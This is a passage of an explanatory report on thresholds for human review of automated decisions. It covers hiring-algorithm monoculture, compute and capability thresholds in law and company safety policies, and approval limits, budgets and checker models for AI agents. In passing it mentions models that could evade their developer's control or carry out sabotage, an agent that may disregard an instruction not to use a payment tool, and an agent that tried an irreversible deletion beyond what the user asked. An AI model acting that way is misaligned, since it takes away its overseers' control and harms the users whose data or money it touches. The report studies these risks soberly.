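The researchers then ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But people don't apply to 495 jobs, and when the researchers limited applicants to positions linked to their earlier choices, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

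The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment that had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US employers. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as would be expected if employers decided independently. The researchers take this as a sign that a higher rate may be distinctive to centralised algorithmic screening. The comparison is limited because the fictitious résumés were designed to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability, and independent employers who judged them well would often reject the same people. The researchers had no separate measure of ability, so they can't say how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

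### When arbitrary rejection becomes wrong

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an employer does not usually wrong an applicant just by rejecting them for an arbitrary reason. A model might mark someone down for a harmless feature because of a coincidence in its training data, but that person can apply elsewhere. If most employers use the model, the same coincidence keeps the person out of much of the job market, and nobody can give a good reason for such a large loss.

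Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite the case of Kyle Behm, which Cathy O'Neil described in *Weapons of Math Destruction*. One employer after another rejected Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

On this view, the severity of a rejection depends on how many other employers have already rejected the applicant. *Picking on the Same Person* similarly argues that losing one opportunity for a job, education or credit may do little harm, but someone who loses all of them can't take part in society as an equal. The tenth employer to reject an applicant may therefore do far more harm than the first, even if it doesn't know about the earlier rejections.

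### Does a shared model leave more people without jobs?

Peng and Garg object in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how employers rank people. If 10,000 people compete for 7,000 jobs and employers fill them all, 3,000 people won't get one, whether or not employers share a model. When a shared model puts fewer people above the cut-off than there are jobs, employers have to lower the cut-off to fill every job.

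Separate models don't guarantee that good applicants find work either. Hedden and Raghavan give an example in which one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its first choice, so B isn't hired despite coming second on both lists.

In Peng and Garg's model, applicants as a group gain from monoculture, where every firm ranks them with the same algorithm. Anyone above the shared cut-off gets an offer from every firm and can take the job they like best. With independent rankings, an applicant might get only one offer, from a firm near the bottom of their list. But under monoculture firms hire weaker applicants on average, and some strong applicants who would almost certainly have found a job with independent rankings are left without one. These results assume that firms all value the same qualities and that applicants' preferences among firms are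 random. They also assume that firms using different algorithms make independent errors, which the evidence on language models contradicts.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated 60 applicants competing for 30 jobs. When every firm used one language model, applicants who found work got jobs they preferred. A shared model also reduced the advantage of people who could apply widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job with a shared model, but multiplied it by seven when firms ranked people at random.

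Sharing one good model can also lead to better decisions than using many poor ones. In the same simulations, firms hired the best applicants most often when they used the latest models, which were more accurate but also more alike than a random selection. Hedden and Raghavan propose averaging the scores of many models to make one combined model. In their own simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that all used the combined model hired better people than firms that each used a separate model, which in turn did better than firms that shared one ordinary model. They concede that the combined model may be impractical because somebody would have to pay for all the separate models and data. A single model might also make discrimination easier to find and correct.

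The argument from fixed numbers works for jobs but much less well for loans, bank accounts or benefits. If ten banks share a model that wrongly classes 2% of good borrowers as bad, those borrowers get no loan, and nobody else necessarily gets one in their place. With more independent models, fewer people would be turned away by every bank.

Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. If a shared system underrates someone after a few unlucky results, no employer tries that person and discovers the mistake. They simulated 1,000 choices between two options with unknown payoffs, in which everyone always picked the option that had done better so far. Separate groups that didn't share information with each other were more likely, taken together, to reveal the better option than one group that shared everything. A company could program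 a shared system to try uncertain candidates, but few recruiters want to take a chance on someone for the benefit of other firms.

### Who could measure across organisations?

Suppose a law required human decisions once software had shut 10,000 people out of a job market. The ten employers in the example would cross that threshold together, but none would cross it alone, because a person whom one employer rejects could still apply to the other nine. Someone would have to combine the employers' records to detect this, and none of the automated-decision laws compared earlier requires that.

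The model's provider is in the best position to start tracking applicants across employers. It needs an identifier for each applicant, the result and date of every application, and the version of the model used. Pymetrics already had most of this, which is how the researchers could follow people from one employer to another. But a provider has data only from its own customers, may not know whom they finally hired, and has little reason to publish a figure that could embarrass it.

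A regulator could require records from several providers and match them to find people whom different models had rejected. This matters because models from different companies make similar mistakes. The regulator would need identifiers that work across providers without revealing names, and the legal power to collect them. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission collects yearly workforce figures from companies with at least 100 employees, but the data are grouped and anonymous, so nobody can link one person's results. Discrimination law also gives the commission no clear basis for acting when the people rejected share no protected characteristic.

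An auditor could avoid linking real people's applications by running one set of test applications through many models and calculating the homogenisation ratio directly. This requires access to the models but not to their code. The test would not capture where people actually apply or what employers do with the scores. The auditor would also have to keep each employer's results separate, because merging them can hide disparities. Across all pymetrics positions, 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants were recommended, a ratio of 0.90. US regulators usually suspect discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8. Yet in 10.6% of the positions, the ratio for Black applicants was significantly below 0.8. New York City's guidance on auditing hiring software seems to allow a vendor's data to be merged.

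The most practical arrangement is probably for providers to calculate the figures, a regulator to check and combine them, and auditors to test models from different providers against each other. Voluntary access is a poor basis for this arrangement. Pymetrics let researchers publish unfavourable results, but Bommasani and colleagues worry their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access.

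Linked records would also allow a threshold for individuals. A provider could send an applicant to a human recruiter after four rejections in a row, without showing the recruiter the scores. About 64,000 people in the pymetrics data applied to four or more positions. If a tenth of them were rejected from their first four, the rule would have required about 6,400 human decisions in four years, compared with about 1.75 million rejections by the software. It would not have helped the 84% of applicants who applied to only one position, some of whom may have been rejected elsewhere by other vendors' software.

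Creel and Hellman favour randomness, which doesn't require linked records. If each of the ten employers sharing a model passed a random 5% of the 30,000 rejected applicants to a recruiter, each employer would have 1,500 more applications to read. A rejected applicant would have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of reaching at least one recruiter, so about 12,000 of the 30,000 would get a human decision. If the model is usually right, though, the recruiters would spend most of that time confirming its rejections.

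## Should the threshold attach to the model or to the decision?

A model-level threshold depends on what a model could do, whoever uses it, and puts duties on the developer, mostly before release. For example, ten employers that share a hiring model also share its errors, so a regulator could deal with the model's developer instead of all ten employers. A decision-level threshold depends on how a particular use affects people, and it binds the organisation that uses the software. The benefits agency's €200 limit and Article 22 of the GDPR are both decision-level.

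A model-level threshold can be based on compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, or on capability, meaning what the trained model can do, such as whether it could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. Crossing either kind of threshold usually obliges the developer to test, document or secure the model. Neither is strictly a consequence threshold, because neither requires a caseworker to decide anything.

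### Compute thresholds in force

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

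The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, including the model's size, training data, test results and reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. An unremarkable model could therefore come under the extra duties because many organisations rely on it. But the number of business users doesn't show whether they mostly use the model to translate menus or to screen loan applicants.

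California's threshold is ten times as high. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A model that used 7 × 10²⁵ operations in its original training and 4 × 10²⁵ in later stages would exceed the threshold. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

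SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm. The model must be able to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
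- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version covered harm to 100 or more people. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says an amendment replaced this with California's figure of more than 50. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also has California's compute and revenue figures. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Neither state requires an official to approve a model before release.

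### Capability thresholds at AI companies

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four "capability or usage" thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one covers automated research. The higher of the two weapons thresholds applies to models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The remaining threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. This threshold depends on use as well as ability, so a company could push a model over it just by giving the model more access.

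OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented new ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm if the company added no protections.

The companies disagree about whether manipulation belongs on such a list. Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, treating it as something a developer can test for before release. OpenAI treats persuasion largely as a matter of what people do with a model and handles it outside its framework, partly by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning.

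The figures for harm also differ widely:

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property |
| RAISE Act as first signed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No general figure | No general figure |
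| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No figure | No figure |

As of April 2025, the thresholds for severe harm in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are roughly 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times California's for financial damage. OpenAI says it set them high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, such as a threat to human existence, and handles the legal definitions in separate documents. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under California law without reaching the level of harm that either company's main policy addresses.

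These policies do reserve one decision for people. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how it should affect deployment. That judgement covers everything the model later does for users, most of which nobody at Anthropic will see.

### Harm without a single incident

SB 53 doesn't define "incident". An earlier draft, described in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, covered more than $1 billion in damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Suppose a model commits 1,000 separate frauds without human oversight, each costing its victim $2 million. Under the draft, the frauds would probably have counted as one course of conduct, with $2 billion in total damage. Under the final text, a court could treat each fraud as its own incident, and $2 million is far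 below the limit. It could also treat the faulty model as one incident, but the legislature removed the words that would have made this clear.

The list of three kinds of conduct excludes even more cases. The estimated overcharges from RealPage's rent-setting software were well above $1 billion. If a frontier model had set those rents, it still would not have built a weapon, escaped control or obviously committed a crime on the list. Hiring software that shuts thousands of people out of work would not qualify either.

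So the two state laws leave out most harm that accumulates through ordinary use. A legislature worried about weapons and cyberattacks can reasonably do this, since other laws cover rents and hiring. But a developer's favourable risk report under SB 53 is not evidence that everyday use of the model is safe.

The EU's definition of systemic risk can include gradual harm. It covers foreseeable negative effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale, even without an incident. But the EU gives no figure for how large the effect must be, which leaves the Commission and developers to argue about it.

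### Does compute still track danger?

In 2024, when there was little experience of compute thresholds, researchers disagreed about them. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute was the best available first filter because it rises with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can verify it. They wanted regulators to use compute to find models worth examining but not to choose the safeguards, and to update the thresholds over time. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly.

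Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes the later stages of training, so these models stay below California's threshold even under the state's broad way of counting.

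In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that many recent gains came from better algorithms and that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models and possibly to affect Anthropic more than most competitors.

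Hooker was right that the link between compute and capability would shift quickly, as were Heim and Koessler that regulators would have to revise the numbers. Their point about verification has held up less well, because AI companies keep their compute figures secret and outsiders had been overestimating Anthropic's. A regulator with the power to demand records could still check the figures. Compute may also still identify the strongest models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" is consistent with Anthropic's top models having used more than 10²⁶.

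Lowering the compute threshold helps only for a limited time. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a rate that Anthropic's policy uses as an illustration. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. Soon after that, it would fall below a threshold of 10²⁵ too.

How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If a legislature wants to monitor frontier developers, it can let the threshold stop covering older capabilities. SB 53 takes this approach, and from 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions so that they still cover the frontier. But a model that can help someone make a nerve agent doesn't become safer because a better model comes out. A threshold meant to guard against that danger has to keep falling, and it will eventually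 cover developers far smaller than Anthropic.

One alternative is to measure a result of training instead of the effort. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Under his proposal, a company would not go past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better algorithms lower the loss, so this measure reflects them, unlike compute. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in relying on loss. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, so a limit on loss alone could miss abilities that a model gains during that stage.

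### Acting on a forecast

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

The threshold can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second, which Anthropic used, requires the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly due in large part to automated research. If capabilities normally grew each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in compute, a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The second measures the company's whole rate of progress, so Anthropic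 could cross the threshold while maintaining, as it did a day earlier, that its newest model had not.

A good reason to accept forecasts is that better security takes time to build. If it takes nine months, a company that waits to observe the acceleration will go nine months without that security. Anthropic had already admitted in its filings that it once failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

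The weakness is that outsiders can't check the forecast. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to internal data, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zinner notes that the redactions covered forecasts for future models. Measurements of past progress were also open to dispute. METR calculated from Anthropic's private August figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. It considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

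By contrast, a benefits agency can test its forecast. If it predicts from a sample that its software will get 2% of cases wrong, it can check that against a few thousand more cases. Anthropic's prediction concerns models that don't exist yet, so a numerical threshold works more like a standard, which the company interprets for itself.

Anthropic did declare the threshold crossed, which counts against the suspicion that companies will always forecast in their own favour. However, crossing it mainly leads to more logging, security research, safety testing and external review, and doesn't require a halt. If it led to a six-month pause, forecasting 2 instead of 1.97 would cost a company a great deal of money, so it would have a strong reason to forecast 1.97.

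OpenAI uses uncertainty differently. In a post on a new model's results, it said it could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattacks. Under this approach, developers must show that a model is below the threshold. This makes sense when precautions are cheap compared with the harm. If safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss, they are worth adding whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%. But developers may be unable to rule out much. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out an earlier version of its research threshold was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

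### The case for testing the model

Decision-level rules assume that a responsible organisation stands between the software and the people it affects. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen has already made the human decision, so requiring one adds no protection. If 500 million people use a model and one in 50 million would use it to attempt mass murder, there are ten such users. Their requests are hidden among billions of harmless ones, and a review that finds them only after an attack can't prevent it.

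A developer can act earlier, by training the model to refuse, screening requests or delaying release until its safeguards work. There are also only a few frontier developers, so a regulator can know all of them by name. Release can be irreversible, because once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them, and no later rule will get every copy back.

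### The case for testing the decision

Robodebt used no trained model, so its training compute was zero and no model-level threshold would have covered it. Such a threshold could also cover a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train but is used to suggest dinner recipes, which don't need human approval.

Pre-release tests also can't detect most of what goes wrong in a benefits office. A developer doesn't know whether the agency's income records are out of date, or whether claimants understand the letters. Even a flawless model would have applied the Dutch tax office's all-or-nothing rule if officials had told it to.

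Decision-level limits also stay current longer, because losing a home is just as bad whichever model recommended the eviction. The agency's €200 limit needs adjusting for inflation every few years, while a compute threshold can be out of date by the time the law takes effect.

Each side is right about a different kind of harm. A regulator that has to prevent a biological attack should start with the model, because it can't rely on the user. A regulator protecting claimants, borrowers or job applicants should start with the decision, because the user is an organisation it can inspect and the danger comes mostly from how that organisation uses the software.

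### Letting the model's tier change the limit

The EU AI Act applies tests to both models and decisions but barely connects them. The developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has extra duties, but switching to that model doesn't change which of an agency's decisions need a person.

In Anthropic's policy, a capability threshold for the model leads to checks on individual uses. Once a model reaches the lower weapons threshold, automated filters must screen its use for dangerous requests, and trusted users can get exemptions. But software does most of the checking, which is unavoidable with so many requests.

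A benefits agency could go further and let a model's tier lower the agency's €200 limit. Suppose the agency chose €200 because its software gets 2% of decisions wrong and it accepts an expected loss of €4 per decision (0.02 × €200). With the same tolerance, the limit would be €100 for a weak model that errs in 4% of cases and €800 for a frontier model that errs in 0.5%.

The agency may not want to trust the frontier model with the full €800, because the model's rare failures may be hard to predict from tests. Other agencies may also be using the same model, so they could all fail together. The model could also do more damage if someone manipulated it. The agency could therefore divide the limit by four for any model whose developer has reported that it crossed a capability threshold, which would return the frontier model's limit to €200.

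The divisor can be too large. If the agency divided by 16, the frontier model's limit would be €50, half that of the weak model. Managers who wanted fewer reviews would then have a reason to choose the weak model, although it makes eight times as many mistakes. The agency should therefore base the limit on measured errors and use the tier only to adjust it.

The agency can measure errors itself by having caseworkers recheck a sample. It can't determine a model's tier, because it has neither the developer's compute records nor the expertise to test for dangerous capabilities. A law that tied the requirement for a human decision to the tier would have to make developers tell customers each model's tier and when it changes. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but lets them redact what they consider necessary to protect trade secrets or security.

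## How are thresholds set for AI agents that take many small actions?

The benefits agency can apply its €200 limit because its software makes one decision about one household at a time. An AI agent's work is harder to divide into separate decisions, because an agent is a system that plans and carries out a chain of actions, using tools such as a web browser, a company database or a payment account. Definitions vary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an agent as planning, deciding and acting with some independence over several steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent.

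Suppose an office manager tells an agent to restock the supply room. The agent might open fifty supplier pages, compare prices, place forty orders and email three firms about deliveries. Hardly any of these actions looks important on its own, so the agent may never reach a threshold that applies to each action separately. But if the manager has to approve every action, doing the shopping without the agent would be quicker.

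### When every step passes

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90 in one day. Each is under the $100 limit, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit, which can't be detected by checking each purchase separately.

A total can also change after the check. In another of their examples, an insurer wants a manager to see any account with more than $250,000 of losses in five years. An agent finds $210,000 in the first document and clears the account, then finds another $75,000 in the second. Nothing repeats the check, so the insurer automatically quotes on an account with $285,000 of losses.

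The agents' own work can lower the number that the threshold depends on. Suppose a person must decide any application with three or more serious problems. The agents find four, then correct an address, merge a duplicate record and judge one discrepancy too small to matter. One problem remains, so the application no longer goes to a person. Each step may be defensible, and no agent is trying to avoid review.

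Kurady and colleagues propose checking cumulative totals directly, repeating checks just before the final action, and recounting from the original documents. Their examples are constructed, and they haven't tested the remedy in a real workplace. The remedy also depends on attributing actions to the right person or company, since a customer with two accounts has two separate totals. Several agents can cause a similar problem. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that agents together can carry out actions that none of them could alone, and the European Commission's draft guidelines would assess linked agents together.

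### Singapore's checkpoints

IMDA advises organisations to require human approval at "significant checkpoints", and gives four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
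- limits that users set themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount

IMDA lets each organisation set the amounts. The checkpoint for unusual behaviour can catch mistakes that a spending limit would miss. In 2025, according to AARP, an early OpenAI agent called Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs. Few people would set a spending limit that low, but a check against normal egg prices would have stopped the order.

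IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The new version advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because few interventions and fast responses may mean reviewers are approving actions without checking them. It also now covers risks from agents interacting with each other, and explains why limits should be built into the system where possible. An agent may disregard a written instruction not to use a payment tool, but it can't call one that the system blocks.

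One of the company case studies added in the update covers Dayos, an automation company that sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether human review is practical. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

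Dayos puts access requests in the first group because it considers them fully reversible. That seems optimistic, because although an administrator can withdraw access in seconds, the person may already have read a confidential file.

### What developers let their agents do

AI developers mostly set their rules by type of action. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for an agent that works in the user's browser. Claude can ask before each action, check its own actions for safety and ask only when needed, or act without approvals or automatic checks. The second mode is the default in the newer version of the side panel.

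Some rules apply in every mode. Claude needs permission to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter sensitive information into a website. It may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete files or messages, even with permission. An earlier version of Anthropic's guide allowed permanent deletions with the user's permission. Neither rule covers sending a message in the user's name, but Anthropic advises users to watch such work closely or approve it manually.

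These rules forbid the agent from making any purchase, whether it is for €5 or €5,000. This keeps small purchases from adding up to a large one, but it also rules out routine tasks such as restocking the supply room.

OpenAI relies more on asking users. It designed ChatGPT to request confirmation before consequential actions, and its *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users to review those requests. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the agent also asks by default before it uses a website.

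OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that let users require approval for everything a connected app does or only for changes. Administrators can choose "Never ask" for some apps, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls security and compliance for plugins and apps*, and OpenAI also offers them a setting that automatically approves "low-risk" actions. "Consequential" and "low-risk" are standards, so the software has to judge which of its actions need supervision.

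According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, a user can approve an action once, decline it, or allow that function for the rest of the session. A user who chooses the session option for the first email won't have to approve later ones in that session. Mistral also warns that pressing the stop button may be too late, because an action that has already reached another system should be considered done.

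### How people use approvals

The most detailed public data come from Anthropic, which in February 2026 published an analysis of 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents its customers had built on Claude. Claude classified each call. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound.

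In a study of AI agents, Anthropic classed about one in 125 tool calls as irreversible. At that rate, a rule requiring approval for irreversible actions would stop an agent about once in 125 actions. But nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually undo a change. An agent that pays invoices would stop far more often. Anthropic also had to examine each call in isolation, so it couldn't measure how often small, reversible actions combined to have a large effect.

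Anthropic could follow whole sessions of its own coding agent, Claude Code. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for newer users. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

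Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the data give it some support, at least for programming, where people can test code before they release it. A manager who watches an agent send a payment has nothing to test and may have only a second to interrupt.

*The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that people approve 93% of agents' requests. That could mean the agents rarely propose anything wrong, or that people have stopped reading the requests.

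Developers use a second AI model to check an agent's actions before they run. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Anthropic's checker would block this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats that use the checker. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the checker misses.

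### Forty purchases of €450

Suppose the office manager's agent may spend up to €500 per purchase without approval. In one week it makes 40 purchases of €450, or €18,000 in total. Four of the purchases can't be returned. The table compares four rules, assuming that the manager approves every request and extends a budget by its original amount each time it runs out.

| Rule | First stop | Spending without approval before a person looks | Interruptions |
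|---|---|---|---|
| €500 limit per purchase | None | €18,000 | 0 |
| Running budget of €5,000 a week | 12th purchase | €4,950 | 3 |
| €6,000 limit on the whole task | 14th purchase | €5,850 | 2 |
| Approval for anything irreversible | First purchase that can't be returned | Up to €16,200 | 4 |

The €500 limit would stop the purchase of a single €3,000 printer, which the weekly budget would allow, but it stops none of these 40 purchases. Lowering it to €400 would stop all of them and interrupt the manager 40 times.

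A running budget catches fast spending. If the agent bought one €450 item each working day, it would spend only €2,250 a week and could reach €18,000 in eight weeks without being stopped. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, therefore combines a limit per transaction with rolling daily, weekly and monthly budgets. A rolling 30-day budget of €8,000 would stop this agent at its 18th purchase.

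A limit on the whole task works however fast the agent acts, but someone has to estimate the cost in advance, and three tasks of €6,000 each could still add up to €18,000. This kind of limit suits predictable work. In another of IMDA's case studies, the company Terminal 3 has an agent run its payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and the hardware blocks anything outside the authorised limits.

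The rule for irreversible actions catches actions that no spending threshold would, such as an email to every customer. The number of approvals it requires depends on how "irreversible" is defined. If the office treated all payments as irreversible, as IMDA's examples do, the manager would have to approve all 40. A returnable purchase is reversible only if somebody notices the mistake before the return period ends.

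For this office, the weekly budget and the rule for irreversible purchases would work well together. They would interrupt the manager at most seven times, and the €500 limit could stay in place for large single items. But the approval request for the 12th purchase must also show the previous 11, because a manager who sees only the latest €450 order has little reason to refuse it.

A delay can replace some of these interruptions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests a cooling-off period before transactions clear. If suppliers held orders for a day, the manager could review each day's purchases together and cancel the mistakes, but deliveries would be slower.

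### One budget for many agents

A budget for each agent doesn't limit what the agents spend together. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated a company where a price alert gave all 50 purchasing agents a reason to buy at once. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, but the company could tolerate having only $250,000 at risk in a trading day, after counting what it could recover from cancelled or resold orders.

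When the agents had only individual limits, they exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by an average factor of 2.4, even though every order was within the rules. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48. A shared budget prevented this in all 300 runs with 50 agents. Before each order, the system reserved 52% of the price from the budget as a cautious estimate of the loss if the order went wrong, so a $15,000 order used $7,800. The system refused any order that would exceed the budget.

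The shared budget allowed ordinary purchases before the alert, but only 14% of the purchases in the rush that followed, some of which may have been good. It then blocked ordinary orders until the next period. Letting a person approve a limited number of extra orders restored 93% of the activity after the rush. Stopping the agents only once losses appeared worked less well. With a delay in noticing the losses, the company ended up at 2.2 times its limit.

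The result depends on estimating losses correctly. When the system reserved half as much as it should have, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs. In a separate test, the alert itself reduced the recoverable share of the price from 75% to 25%. The company then exceeded its limit in 59% of runs, while the system's records still showed it within budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler present the work as a feasibility study, and no company has used the system.

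### Combining amount, reversibility and risk

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule that an agent must ask a person if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its spending limit. If "cost" means the price of the next purchase, 36 of the 40 purchases in the office example would still go through without approval. If it means the total so far, the limit acts as a running budget.

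*A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (Sarker, 2026) scores a decision by multiplying its possible impact, from 0 to 1, by the system's lack of confidence in it. As with other combined scores, one factor can offset the other, so a decision with an impact of 0.9 and 99% confidence scores only 0.009. Sarker therefore adds a separate limit on impact.

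*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats reversibility as the most important criterion, but also considers time. If an agent has to act within ten seconds and a competent person needs two minutes to review the action, approval isn't possible. The organisation must then either let the agent act under supervision or not automate the action.

There is little evidence for these combined rules. Sarker tested the scoring only on synthetic decisions and says that the results don't show how it would perform in use. The bank scheme in Goujon's *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) has no measured results. An organisation could get better evidence with little effort by running last quarter's orders through each rule. It could then count the interruptions and how many of the orders it later regretted would have reached a person.

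## Can a bright line survive gaming and splitting?

The office manager's agent stayed under its €500 limit forty times without trying to avoid approval. An organisation may well try to avoid approval, because crossing a bright line can cost it a lot of money and stopping just short costs nothing.

Suppose a law covered every system that makes 100,000 or more decisions a year, and required a person to decide all of that system's refusals. The benefits agency, with 1,000,000 decisions a year, would have four ways around it:

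- It could split the software into several systems that each stay below 100,000, which is salami-slicing.
- It could relabel the software as something the law doesn't cover, such as "decision support".
- It could add a nominal human, who confirms each refusal without reading the file.
- It could manipulate the estimate, for instance by forecasting 95,000 decisions.

A defence against one of these tactics can be useless against another. For example, counting several systems as one to prevent splitting doesn't help a claimant whose refusal a clerk confirmed in two seconds.

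### When splitting pays

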